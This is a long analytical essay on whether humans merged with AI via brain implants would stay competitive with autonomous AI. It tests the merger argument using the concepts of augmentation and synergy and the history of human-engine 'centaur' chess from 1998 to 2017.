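# Whether merged humans would stay competitive against fully autonomous AI

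## The argument for merging and the terms needed to test it

Human–AI merger is the proposal to join a person and an artificial intelligence so closely, through a brain implant or some deeper integration, that the two think and decide as one. Its best-known advocates, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, run technology companies. Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in favour of a merge in 2017, and his new brain-interface company, Merge Labs, launched publicly in January 2026. In *The Merge*, a Life magazine story about the first Neuralink patient, Vance describes "the Merge" as Silicon Valley's name for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Nobody has reached that moment, and the patient in the story uses his implant to move a cursor.

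Advocates propose merging with AI as a way for people to keep control of a world that contains machines more intelligent than they are. A merged human would be a person joined to an AI, with the biological brain doing some of the work. The competitor would be an autonomous AI, meaning one that does a whole task with no human taking part in the decisions. The proposal therefore depends on how the merged human would fare against an AI working alone, and on whether competition would leave the brain any of the work.

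### The argument and its sources

None of the advocates sets the case out formally, but their statements fit together into three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will surpass unaided people.
2. People whom AI surpasses lose control.
3. Merger raises people to the AI's level.
4. Therefore merger keeps people in control.

Musk told a television interviewer in 2018 that it was obvious that "digital intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a substantial margin", according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. In *The Merge*, Altman reached the same premise from a more general claim, that scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them. He concluded that superhuman AI will come unless humanity destroys itself first.

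The two men give different reasons for the second premise. Altman expects two species that both want dominance to fight, because only one can have it. Musk thinks people lose out even without a fight. "Even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind," he said at a Neuralink presentation in 2019, according to Verdict. A merger might therefore address Altman's concern but not Musk's, because putting people and AI on one team could remove a motive for conflict and still leave the people with nothing useful to do.

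Musk's mechanism for the third premise is bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between brain and machine. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) explained that he sees Neuralink's medical work as a step along the way and the interface as a defence against an AI that suddenly overtakes humanity. Musk repeated the point in a 2024 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, which Ma (2024) covered in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a*. According to a transcript on the fan site Muskwiki, the company's long-term aspiration is to "improve the AI human symbiosis by increasing the bandwidth of the communication". An AI could communicate at terabits per second, and Musk compared its dealings with a slow human partner to talking to a tree.

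Altman's idea of a merge is much looser. It could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot, and in 2017 he thought it had begun a few years earlier. As evidence, he wrote, "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when," and added that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms. This fits poorly with his conclusion, because if that is an early merger, the machine controls the person.

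Advocates of merging also disagree about how much it would secure. Musk made the strongest claim in 2020, when he described a future "controlled by the combined will of the people of Earth", as quoted in the headline of CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People Of* (2020). A year earlier he had said only that a good interface would let people "go along for the ride", suggesting they would be passengers. Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he described was for humanity to serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer used. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* is closer to Musk's 2020 claim, since it counts the fusion of man and machine among the breakthroughs people would need to keep their "collective grasp on the world".

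D. Scott Phoenix, a technology entrepreneur, made an economic argument for merging at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2026. He compared merging with AI to the union of two cells that gave rise to complex life two billion years ago. "If we stay separate, AI is not a tool. It's a replacement," he said (TED, *Bold ideas, big stakes*, 2026). He expected implants to spread through the workplace. One colleague would get an implant, and the others would hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with" (quoted in Center for Genetics and Society, 2026).

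People still invest in these ideas and make plans based on them. Merge Labs has raised about $252 million, reportedly with OpenAI as the largest single investor, according to in.gr's *Το σχέδιο του Σαμ Άλτμαν, CEO της OpenAI, να ενσωματώσει την τεχνητή* (2026). The company gives its mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". Olson's *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (2026) reported that Musk justified a planned increase in Neuralink's production by citing the need to keep pace with superintelligent AI. It also reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build such systems, wants to put off having children until implants can augment the children's intelligence.

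According to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to no longer be in control in ten. This forecast fits his first two premises, but it is hard to reconcile with his conclusion unless he thinks merger will arrive too late or reach too few people.

Some critics reject the argument entirely. In a press article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), Susan Schneider, who directs the Center for the Future of AI, Mind and Society at Florida Atlantic University, said the idea that people must merge with AI to survive struck her as "very twisted". She would rather see AI developed to protect privacy and promote human flourishing. Her objection concerns whether merging is necessary. Whether it would work is a separate question, and the answer depends on a premise the advocates do not state.

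### The missing premise

In Phoenix's office, some workers have an implant and others don't. Suppose he is right that those with implants outperform those without. If premise 1 holds, an employer can also run the AI without a worker. Merged workers must then be worth choosing over the AI alone as well, and outperforming their unaided colleagues doesn't guarantee that they are.

The gap in the argument is easy to miss because "merger raises people to the AI's level" can mean two things. It can mean that a merged human has the AI's abilities at her disposal, which is nearly true by definition. It can also mean that she and the AI, working as one, perform at least as well as the AI would without her. The conclusion about control depends on the second meaning, so the argument needs the additional premise that a merged human matches an autonomous AI.

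Merged humans might stay competitive against fully autonomous AI if they alone had the best AI. But the argument for merging includes no reason to expect this, and anyone who can connect a model to a brain can presumably also run the same model without the brain.

### Augmentation and synergy

Two quantities keep the comparisons apart. Let P(H) be the performance of the person alone on some task, P(A) that of the AI alone, and P(H+A) that of the human-AI team, whether the two work through a screen or an implant. Then:

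Augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

Synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is the team's gain over the person alone, while synergy is its gain over the better of its two members. Altman's recent language describes augmentation. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people", a remark that The Nation (2026) set beside his 2017 post. The missing premise is about synergy. If AI has surpassed unaided people, P(A) is larger than P(H), so claiming that a merged human matches an autonomous AI means claiming that synergy is not negative.

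Suppose a person scores 60 on a 100-question test, an AI scores 90, and the two working together score 80. Augmentation is 80 − 60 = +20, and synergy is 80 − 90 = −10. The person benefits from working with the AI, which raises her score by a third, but anyone who only wants correct answers would do better to use the AI alone.

A human-AI team can score lower than its better member. Suppose the AI answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly, and a person may replace any answer with her own. She corrects 4 of the AI's 10 mistakes but replaces 14 of its correct answers with wrong ones, so the team gets 90 + 4 − 14 = 80 right. Synergy under this arrangement is the number of mistakes she corrects minus the number of errors she introduces.

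The most she could add to the team's score depends on how her knowledge overlaps with the AI's. If she knows the answer to 6 of the 10 questions it misses, a team that always went with whichever member was right would score 96. If the AI already knows everything she knows, the team can't score above 90, however good its judgement. Researchers call such differences in strengths and errors complementarity. Complementarity makes synergy possible, but the team still has to recognise which member is right, and a weaker member often struggles to judge that.

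An advocate of merger might point out that a merged human can always match the AI's score by accepting its answer. But this only raises synergy to zero, which means her brain contributes nothing to the result. Checking each answer first takes time, which lowers P(H+A) on any task where speed counts. A faster connection of the kind Musk wants would get information to her sooner, but it would not by itself enable her to improve on the AI's answer.

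### Why chess became the test case

In chess, a centaur is a person who consults engines, the programs that calculate and evaluate moves, but makes the final choice of move. The centaur enters candidate moves into one or more engines and compares their assessments before deciding. The first organised form was Advanced Chess, launched in 1998, in which each player consults an engine during the game. Freestyle chess later opened tournaments to any mix of people and engines, including engines alone. Centaurs won notable victories in these events, and advocates of human-AI partnership have cited them ever since. Only games between a centaur and an engine playing alone give evidence of synergy, because a game between two centaurs just shows which centaur is better.

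Chess also has a common measure for people, engines and teams, the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). Equal ratings give an expected score of 50 percent, a lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, 200 points 76 percent and 400 points 91 percent. Solving for D gives D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)), so a player who scores 75 percent against an opponent is performing about 191 points above that opponent. An expected score differs from a chance of winning because draws count. Over 100 games, a player can score 55 percent with 10 wins and 90 draws or with 55 wins and 45 losses.

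Augmentation and synergy can be calculated by subtracting ratings. Suppose a person is rated 2500, an engine 3000, and a centaur combining the two 3050. Augmentation is the centaur's rating minus the person's, or 550 points, and synergy is the centaur's rating minus the engine's, or 50. Against the unaided person, the centaur's expected score would be about 96 percent and the engine's about 95, so even an impressive result against unaided people would hardly distinguish the two. Against the engine, the centaur's expected score would be 57 percent, which would show the human contribution.

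Detecting a small synergy takes many games. In a 100-game match with no draws, chance alone typically moves the score by about five percentage points in either direction, and a score five points above even corresponds to an advantage of 35 Elo. Frequent draws reduce the noise, but one tournament victory is still weak evidence for a small synergy.

Chess became the standard test case because all three baselines can be measured there. The person, the engine and the team face the same positions under the same rules, and every game has an undisputed result. Few professions offer anything comparable. In law, for example, nobody has rated a lawyer alone, a legal AI alone and the pair together on the same cases. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes chess as a controlled environment for comparing human and artificial decisions. It maps 84 groups of chess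 studies from 2023 to 2026 and finds human-AI collaboration among the less explored subjects. It also cautions against inferring synergy just because people play better with AI, a mistake that is easy to make when a study reports only P(H) and P(H+A).

In chess the goal is fixed, so players don't have to decide what is worth pursuing, and a centaur by definition gives the person the final say on every move. These conditions make chess a clear example but limit how well it applies to situations where people disagree about goals and no one is guaranteed the final say.

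### Three separate questions

The argument for merging runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

Whether the human adds anything is a question about synergy, and experiments can answer it for a particular task, person and AI. The answer may differ between tasks and change as the AI improves, so a result from one year is a poor guide to a later one.

*Would competition remove a human who adds nothing?* A synergy of −10 measures only performance. Whether anyone removes the human because of it depends on what she costs, who bears the loss from keeping her, and whether laws or customers require a person. Competition might also remove a human who does add something, if the gain were worth less than her time.

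Whether a merged human is competitive and whether she is in control are separate questions. Control here means decision authority, the power to set the goal, approve an action or stop it, regardless of who does the work. A client with no legal training has decision authority over a skilled lawyer but contributes nothing to the drafting. Conversely, a merged human and her AI could be the most productive pair in their field while the AI chose the goals and her brain supplied a few useful corrections. Strad, a recent graduate who finds some hope in merging, asks on the Effective Altruism Forum whether being connected to a superintelligence would give people full control of it. Musk's 2020 claim assumes that it would, but neither he nor Altman describes how the human part would keep the power to overrule the rest.

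## 1960 to 2013: Human-computer teams win at chess

People proposed joining humans to computers before any computer could beat a chess master. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly". He had tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements to a common scale. After several hours of calculation, he needed only a few seconds to see what the data meant.

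Licklider based his division of labour on this. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that the program didn't cover. Computers would do the routine work between decisions, such as running simulations, transforming data and making a first evaluation of a suggested course of action. He predicted that the partnership would do intellectual work much better than "man alone". He had no reason to compare it with a computer alone, because the computers of 1960 could only work through problems that somebody had already formulated.

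Licklider thought human-computer symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

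He also described a partnership that he did not consider symbiosis. In some large control systems, the operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". A merged human whose brain did only the leftover work would fit this description.

### From Deep Blue to León

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. No reigning champion had lost a match to a computer before. Kasparov responded by proposing that people and chess programs play on the same side. The British computer scientist Donald Michie had suggested a similar "consultation chess" in 1972, but Kasparov was prominent enough to get such games organised.

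Garry Kasparov played the first Advanced Chess match in León, Spain, in June 1998 against Veselin Topalov, a Bulgarian grandmaster. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5. In the third and fourth games only, they could also consult a database of about a million past games. The match ended 3–3.

A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. He compared the two results in "The Chess Master and the Computer", a 2010 essay in The New York Review of Books, and explained that the engine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. This is plausible, because players who differ mainly in how well they calculate will differ much less once both have an engine to calculate for them.

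Ten games are too few to show it, though. If Kasparov was 100 Elo points stronger, Topalov would expect about 2.2 points from six games without any help, and would need only a little luck to score 3. The 4–0 result was the unusually lopsided one. Later results at León also suggest that differences between players survived. Viswanathan Anand of India won the event three years running, from 1999 to 2001, before losing to Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. Since both sides had an engine in every game, León gave no evidence of synergy.

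### The freestyle tournaments

The PAL/CSS tournaments were eight online events held between 2005 and 2008. The PAL Group, an Abu Dhabi company, sponsored them, and the German computer-chess magazine *Computerschach und Spiele* ran them on a server belonging to the chess software company ChessBase. Entrants could play alone or in teams and use any engine, database, book or human adviser. In the first six events they could also enter an engine playing by itself, so centaurs could face unaided engines, which they could not do at León.

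A typical event had an open main stage over one weekend, in which players met opponents with similar scores, and a final for the top eight or ten on a later weekend. The first event instead ended in knockout matches of four games each. The usual time limit was 60 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move, much faster than correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. The second event used a shorter limit (45 minutes plus 5 seconds) and the seventh a longer one (90 minutes plus 30 seconds). The events drew both titled and untitled players. About 150 people from 37 countries entered the second event, including more than 30 with international titles.

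An entry called ZackS won the first event in June 2005, and spectators guessed that a grandmaster was behind it, perhaps Kasparov. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the team as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with American ratings of 1685 and 1398. Using three ordinary PCs, they won the final 2½–1½ against Vladimir Dobrov, a Russian grandmaster working with a colleague rated above 2600. Some grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher than the amateurs. A player 1,000 points behind is expected to score about one point in 300 games, so almost all of the team's strength came from its engines and how it used them.

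They were weak chess players, but they had a lot of practice at operating engines. Stephen was a statistician who had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server, as he told ChessBase in *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

### Hydra against people with engines

Hydra, a supercomputer built around special chess hardware, was the favourite. The PAL Group paid for both the machine and the tournament. One of Hydra's designers put its strength above 3000 Elo. Two versions entered in 2005, and neither reached the quarter-finals. The 16-processor machine played without human help and scored 3½ out of 8, while the 32-processor machine played with some human intervention and scored 4. The Hydra team told ChessBase that the larger machine was running a version installed two days earlier that hadn't been fully tested, but reported no such problem with the smaller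 one.

Later that month the 32-processor Hydra played Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, who had no computer. Hydra won 5½–½, a performance about 417 rating points above his. Only weeks earlier, it had finished mid-table among people with PCs. For 2005, this contrast is good evidence that engines helped people enormously. It is weaker evidence that the teams were better than engines alone, because many of those people were running good commercial engines, and some engines did better alone than Hydra did. One unassisted entry, Dieb Fritz, reached the quarter-finals before losing to a grandmaster with a computer. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that the other seven quarter-finalists all had people choosing the moves, and that six of them were titled players.

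Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster from Berlin, had more time against Hydra and could consult other engines. He won both games of a six-month correspondence match against an older version, then drew a third game with the 32-processor version in December 2005 after another five months. He scored 2½ out of 3 even though his rating in ordinary chess has never been above 2128, which would give him an expected score below 1 percent against a 3000-rated opponent. But nobody let his engines play Hydra for the same number of months without him, so we can't tell how much he added.

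### What the human did

The work began before the game, with the choice of opening, and ZackS won the third game of the final largely because of that choice. The team explained in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005) that Dobrov had prepared a good answer to their usual line against the Najdorf, a popular variation of the Sicilian Defence, so they switched to another line that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. On move 16, Stephen pushed a pawn where the standard opening books had White retreat a bishop, an idea he had found in a correspondence game a few months before. By then Dobrov had used several minutes, while ZackS had gained two from the time added for each move.

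After the opening, the two men picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from moves the engines agreed on, and divided the lines between them. When either found a promising continuation, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They sometimes overruled both. On move 23 of the same game, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first, but the men played a queen move because it made Dobrov's only sensible plan harder to carry out.

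Overruling an engine made sense only for a player who knew where it went wrong. An engine searches a limited number of moves ahead, so it can misjudge a position when the decisive event lies just beyond that limit, a problem called the horizon effect. ZackS considered seeing past it one of their strengths. Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician with a modest club rating of 2163, won the fifth event in 2007 with a single engine, Rybka. In Nickel's *Freestyle Chess* (2007), he described running two copies of it. One searched a single line as deeply as possible on a fast computer, and the other listed two to four alternatives so he could see at a glance whether a move was forced. He doubted that a second engine would add much for a player who already knew which positions the first one misjudged.

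One of Nielsen's wins shows what he meant. The game was heading for a draw, but he knew that Rybka and most other engines were poor at judging king-and-pawn endings many moves ahead. He looked for such an ending and found a rook check that forced a winning one. None of the engines he tested recognised how strong the check was in a reasonable time. The chance arose only because his opponent had made a mistake.

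The human also managed the clock. Nielsen once spent 15 minutes on his eleventh move because he thought the character of a game between centaurs was usually settled early. ZackS saved time in prepared openings and spent it on the middle game. They wrote that their main weakness was very complicated positions they couldn't resolve within the time limit, and they nearly lost a game with such a position in the quarter-final.

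*Freestyle* (Nickel, 2008) said it was no longer clear who was the horse and who was the rider. The better judge might be the person in one position and the engine in the next. Players who thought they knew better than the computer lost, and so did most who trusted it blindly when they faced a strong centaur (a human-computer team). Human judgement could therefore both help and harm a team in the same game, and a good centaur needed a human who knew when to withhold it.

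### Engines alone in the same events

Engines without human help improved quickly relative to centaurs, as the results of four events show.

| Event | Engines alone in the main stage | Engines alone in the final stage | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2005 | One reached the last eight | Lost in the quarter-final | ZackS, two amateurs |
| Second, 2006 | One came first with 7½ out of 8; four of the eight finalists | Best result third | Zor_champ, the sponsor's team, using Hydra |
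| Fifth, 2007 | Two of the ten finalists | Both switched to centaur play | Dagh Nielsen, using Rybka |
| Sixth, 2007 | One came first with 6½ out of 8; five of the ten finalists | The main-stage winner came sixth | Vasik Rajlich's team, using Rybka |

The second event gives the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, came second playing with his engine, and Rybka running unassisted came third, according to Nickel's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. A one-place difference in a short final is very little evidence. The organisers planned to return to the slower time limit for the next event so that the humans could play "a more constructive role". If they were right, how much a human added to the team depended on how long they had to think, even in 2006.

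In the sixth event, about half of the 112 entrants let their engines play automatically, and engines alone took half of the places in the final. Centaurs and engines therefore qualified at about the same rate. This may overstate how well the centaurs did, since one of the five who qualified had time to play only two games as a centaur himself. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) identifies the main-stage winner as Rybka running on 32 processors. Its win was partly due to hardware much more powerful than that of other entrants.

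The finals went better for the humans. No engine playing alone had won the title by then, and the 32-processor machine fell to sixth place in the final, as Nickel (2007) reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. He had predicted that it would struggle once everybody could prepare for it. In the main stage, he hadn't known whether he was facing an engine or a centaur. Opponents in a final could study earlier games and steer an engine into openings that it handled badly. The humans did contribute, but much of their contribution was exploiting an opponent that repeated itself.

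From the seventh event, the organisers required people to enter every move by hand because automatic play had caused technical trouble and, they thought, went against the spirit of freestyle. The official guide, ChessBase's *Eighth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament with $16,000 prize fund* (2008), stated that a person with a machine had turned out "considerably stronger than pure engines". Its author, Nickel, represented the sponsor. His claim fits the finals better than the main stages, and the last two events couldn't openly test it because of the new rule.

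### Measuring the moves

Tournament placings depend on pairings, luck and a handful of games, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tried to measure the quality of the moves instead. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he checked the games with Stockfish 4, an engine released in August of that year. He had run an earlier version of the test in 2010 with the engine Rybka 3. But many freestyle teams had used older versions of Rybka, so that test might have favoured them for choosing moves that a related engine also rated highly. Only a distant ancestor of Stockfish 4 existed when the tournaments took place.

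Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers playing one another in the same years, 2005 to 2008. A performance was one entrant's moves in an event, or in a ten-game stretch of a long match between engines, with a minimum of 100 moves. He used two main measures:

Move match = moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice ÷ all moves

Average error = sum of (value of Stockfish's best move − value of the move played) ÷ all moves

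He calculated both the raw average error and a version that gives less weight to errors in positions where one side is already well ahead. He left out positions where the advantage exceeded three pawns.

Freestyle performances took 8 of the top 10 places on move matching, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. The two groups were nearly equal in number, so if they had been equally good, each would have taken about half the places. On average error, freestyle took slightly less than an even share. Regan traced this to one set of computer games, the long matches run by a testing group called CEGT, whose engines made smaller errors than those in any other computer events of the period.

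The two results are compatible. Suppose a centaur matches Stockfish on 65 moves in 100 and loses 0.1 pawns on each of the other 35. Its average error is 0.035 pawns per move. An engine that matches on only 60 moves but loses 0.05 pawns on each of the other 40 has an average error of 0.02, so it plays more accurately even though it agrees with Stockfish less often. Centaurs may have matched Stockfish more often because many of them consulted several engines and played the moves those engines agreed on, which a later engine would probably choose too.

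Average error reflects playing strength better than the rate of agreement with Stockfish's first choice, since a different move may be just as good. But the comparison of average error was somewhat unfair to the centaurs, because the usual freestyle limit gave a player 75 minutes over 60 moves, while the CEGT engines had three hours. Regan's page also describes no attempt to separate centaurs from engines that entered freestyle events alone, so part of the "freestyle" record may belong to engines, which could make the centaurs look stronger than they were. Regan acknowledged that his analysis used much less computing time per move than the players had, but argued that it could still detect differences in overall quality.

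The study therefore supports only the claim that freestyle entrants as a group produced some of the best chess of their time, at a level comparable with the best engines. It doesn't measure how much the person added to any team's play, which would require comparing results with and without the person, using the same engine, hardware and time.

### The lesson people drew

In 2005 Kasparov wrote in *New in Chess* that masters with relatively weak machines had eliminated even the strongest computers, a passage quoted in ChessBase's *The $16,000 open-to-all chess tournament*. His 2010 essay focused instead on the amateurs. He argued that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

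The first half of this claim fairly described what happened in June 2005, but it was already doubtful when he published it, because engines had since won two main stages on their own. The second half rested on a final decided by one point in four games, and ZackS never repeated the win. It came seventh in the fifth final and 54th in the main stage of the sixth event. Nickel acknowledged that the team's victory might have been luck.

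The broader claim that skill with engines mattered more than a chess title held up better. By Nickel's count, four of the first seven champions had no international master or grandmaster. Anson Williams, who led the team that won the seventh event, was a London engineer with no rating in ordinary chess. But all seven champions had good opening books and expert knowledge of engines, so the "better process" was a skill that took years to learn.

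Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, applied the lesson to work in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. He had seen Regan's earlier figures while writing it. Cowen treated freestyle chess as a preview of the labour market, in which high earners would be people who worked well with intelligent machines, whether or not they were the best at the task itself. The question for a worker was whether her skills complemented the computer's or the computer did better without her. That is also the right question to ask about the merger argument's missing premise, but a few years of chess results couldn't answer it for other kinds of work. The writer Gwern Branwen later criticised Cowen's use of those results.

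Cowen also did not expect the chess results to last. By late 2013, he and others found it hard to see any major advantage of human-computer teams over engines alone, and they thought the teams were unlikely to keep a significant advantage for much longer.

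## 2014 to 2026: The human contribution to chess shrinks

A few months after Cowen predicted that human-computer teams would lose their advantage, centaurs and engines played each other again in a large online tournament. The Freestyle Battle 2014 ran on the InfinityChess server from 4 February to 11 April, with a prize fund of $20,000. Each of the thirty invited participants played all the others once, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. According to *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), written by the tournament's director, participants chose before each round whether to play as centaurs, entering the moves by hand, or to let an engine play automatically. Sixteen always played as centaurs, nine usually did, three usually used engines but occasionally played as centaurs, and two always used engines.

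Centaurs and engines met 96 times in the first 18 of the 29 rounds. The centaurs won 24 games, drew 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5, or 55.7 percent. Under the Elo formula, that is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.557 / 0.443), or about 40 rating points.

Forty points was about one year's progress in engines at the time. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014) rated the 2008 version of Rybka at about 3050 and Stockfish 5, a leading engine of 2014, at 3290. Top ratings had therefore risen 240 points in six years, or 40 a year. A centaur using a year-old engine would have had no advantage over a current engine playing alone.

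Over 96 games with this many draws, chance alone typically moves the score by about three percentage points, or 22 Elo points, so the result is compatible with a true centaur advantage of anywhere from zero to about 85 Elo points. The centaurs also happened to have White, who moves first, in 54 of the games, and they scored 65 percent with White but only 44 percent with Black. With an equal number of each, they would have scored about 54 percent, a lead of 31 Elo points.

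Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening, and almost vanished when they gained nothing there. But the engines playing alone also had human help, because they followed opening books that people had prepared. The match therefore can't measure how much that preparation was worth.

Anson Williams and his helpers won the tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games, one point ahead of the runner-up, according to The Week in Chess's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). The final table doesn't separate centaurs from engines, so Nickel's count after 18 rounds is still the best measure of what the humans added.

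### How people helped and hurt their teams

According to Nickel, people could still help in most of the ways they had in the PAL/CSS events, such as managing the clock, comparing programs and exploiting an opposing engine's weaknesses. A person could also use knowledge of pawn structures to choose between moves that an engine scored equally.

One missed win shows how much a person could gain by exploring a variation by hand. In the ninth round Erdogan Günes, a centaur playing Black, could have won with a queen check that prepared a rook sacrifice. The benefit of the sacrifice appeared only about ten moves later, so several engines rated the check as drawn or nearly drawn. Günes trusted them, exchanged pieces and drew. Nickel later tested the position on a four-core PC. Stockfish took three minutes to find the check, and Houdini took 80 minutes to rank it first. But after someone entered the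 check and the next few obvious moves, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. Günes had spent three and a half minutes on his move, enough time to try this. His opponent noticed the danger while watching another engine, Komodo, analyse the same position.

Human involvement also slowed the centaur down. An engine playing alone made its book moves instantly and gained 15 seconds for each, so it left the opening with more time than it started with. It then analysed without interruption, including during its opponent's turn. Centaurs lost time operating their programs, and they sometimes missed a move because they interrupted the search that would have found it.

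They also made clerical mistakes. Juan Molina, who finished sixth, thought other reports of the tournament had ignored these. His *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014) lists 15 games, out of 435, in which he thought a blunder or mishap had distorted the result. Seven involved a mouse slip or a wrongly entered move, and two involved engine bugs. In another, a player short of time resigned a slightly worse position because he wrongly assumed he had blundered.

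Naroditsky, an American grandmaster, made more serious errors of judgement in an experiment in July 2014. To test whether a grandmaster with an old engine could compete with a much better engine, he used Rybka to play against Stockfish 5, which had no opening book. He lost the first two games. In the first, he followed Rybka's top suggestion and lost a pawn for nothing. He then stopped trusting Rybka and rejected its suggestion to exchange pawns, although the exchange would have given him some counterplay. In the second game, he correctly overruled Rybka on move 16 and held the position for another 40 moves. By then he was exhausted, and he lost the game by quickly playing a pawn move that Rybka had only briefly ranked first.

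On its own, Rybka would have an expected score of only about 20 percent against an opponent rated 240 points higher, so we can't tell from two losses whether Naroditsky made it stronger or weaker. But his account shows how hard it was to know when to trust an engine that evaluated most positions better than he did.

### Extra computing as a substitute for the human

Nickel also broke down the results of the Freestyle Battle by engine. The scores below are from the centaurs' side.

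| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, various versions | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |

The centaurs' whole lead came from games against Stockfish and Houdini. They broke even against Cryptic, a private engine used by two players from Abu Dhabi. Cryptic ran on powerful machines with Xeon server processors, while the most common computers in the event were PCs with four or six cores. Nickel thought hardware probably explained why Cryptic did so well in tournaments between engines. Thirty games are too few to show that Cryptic was as good as the centaurs, but the result suggests that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human.

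If a person raises a chess engine's rating by 40 points, her contribution is worth what it would cost to get 40 points from faster hardware. A centaur can buy the faster hardware too, so more computing doesn't remove her advantage over an engine on the same machine. But anyone with a fixed budget has to choose between paying for her time and paying for more processors, and as computing gets cheaper, the same contribution from her is worth less.

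Faster hardware also has diminishing returns. Nickel noticed that ordinary PCs now correctly handled many endgames that had once required much better machines, so opponents with expensive computers could no longer punish mistakes as easily. He thought this was helping to make players more equal and draws more common.

### The advantage becomes negligible

InfinityChess held another $20,000 event, the Ultimate Challenge, in 2017. Molina took part under his user name, Ozymandias, and calculated performance ratings during the tournament. After 20 rounds, his *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* put an engine called Zor at 2600 and the two best centaurs at 2589 and 2588. One entrant was rated slightly higher, but based on only one game. Zor had been lucky in its opponents. In the first 12 rounds it met two players rated more than 200 points lower, and the second followed the same losing line as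 the first until move 26.

These figures come from one participant, who adjusted some results by hand to remove the effects of disconnections and mouse slips. He also found eight cases in which the server had recorded a centaur as an engine or the reverse. Soloman, an entry recorded as an engine, had the same score as Zor after 20 rounds, and Ozymandias later wrote that it had tied for first place. If the records are right, an engine playing alone at least shared the top score. But 89 percent of the games in the first 12 rounds were draws, so a tie for first place is poor evidence that Soloman was the best player, and by his calculation it was only the 17th best.

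In the discussion after the event, participants disagreed about how much a person could still add. Ozymandias wrote in *$20,000 ICUC* that centaurs still played better than engines but by a negligible margin, so that playing as a centaur was "more a question of style than one of strength". Jef Kaan, a correspondence player, said he got better results as a centaur because he could use his own opening analysis and choose aggressive engine moves that matched his intuition. Ozymandias replied that Kaan's opponents had played the opening badly in the two games he believed Kaan had won. Thomas Zipproth, who developed the opening book Cerebellum, warned that mouse slips and lost connections would dominate the results of such events unless players avoided them.

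Patrik Schoupal, a leading centaur since 2007, thought he might not play in any more events. He wrote in a statement posted to the *$20,000 ICUC* thread that engines could now draw a game on their own, and that a person could no longer suggest anything the engines didn't already see. His opinion carries some weight because he had just finished 20 rounds near the top of the field as a centaur, and had reason to want humans to still contribute.

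### Neural networks reach beyond the horizon

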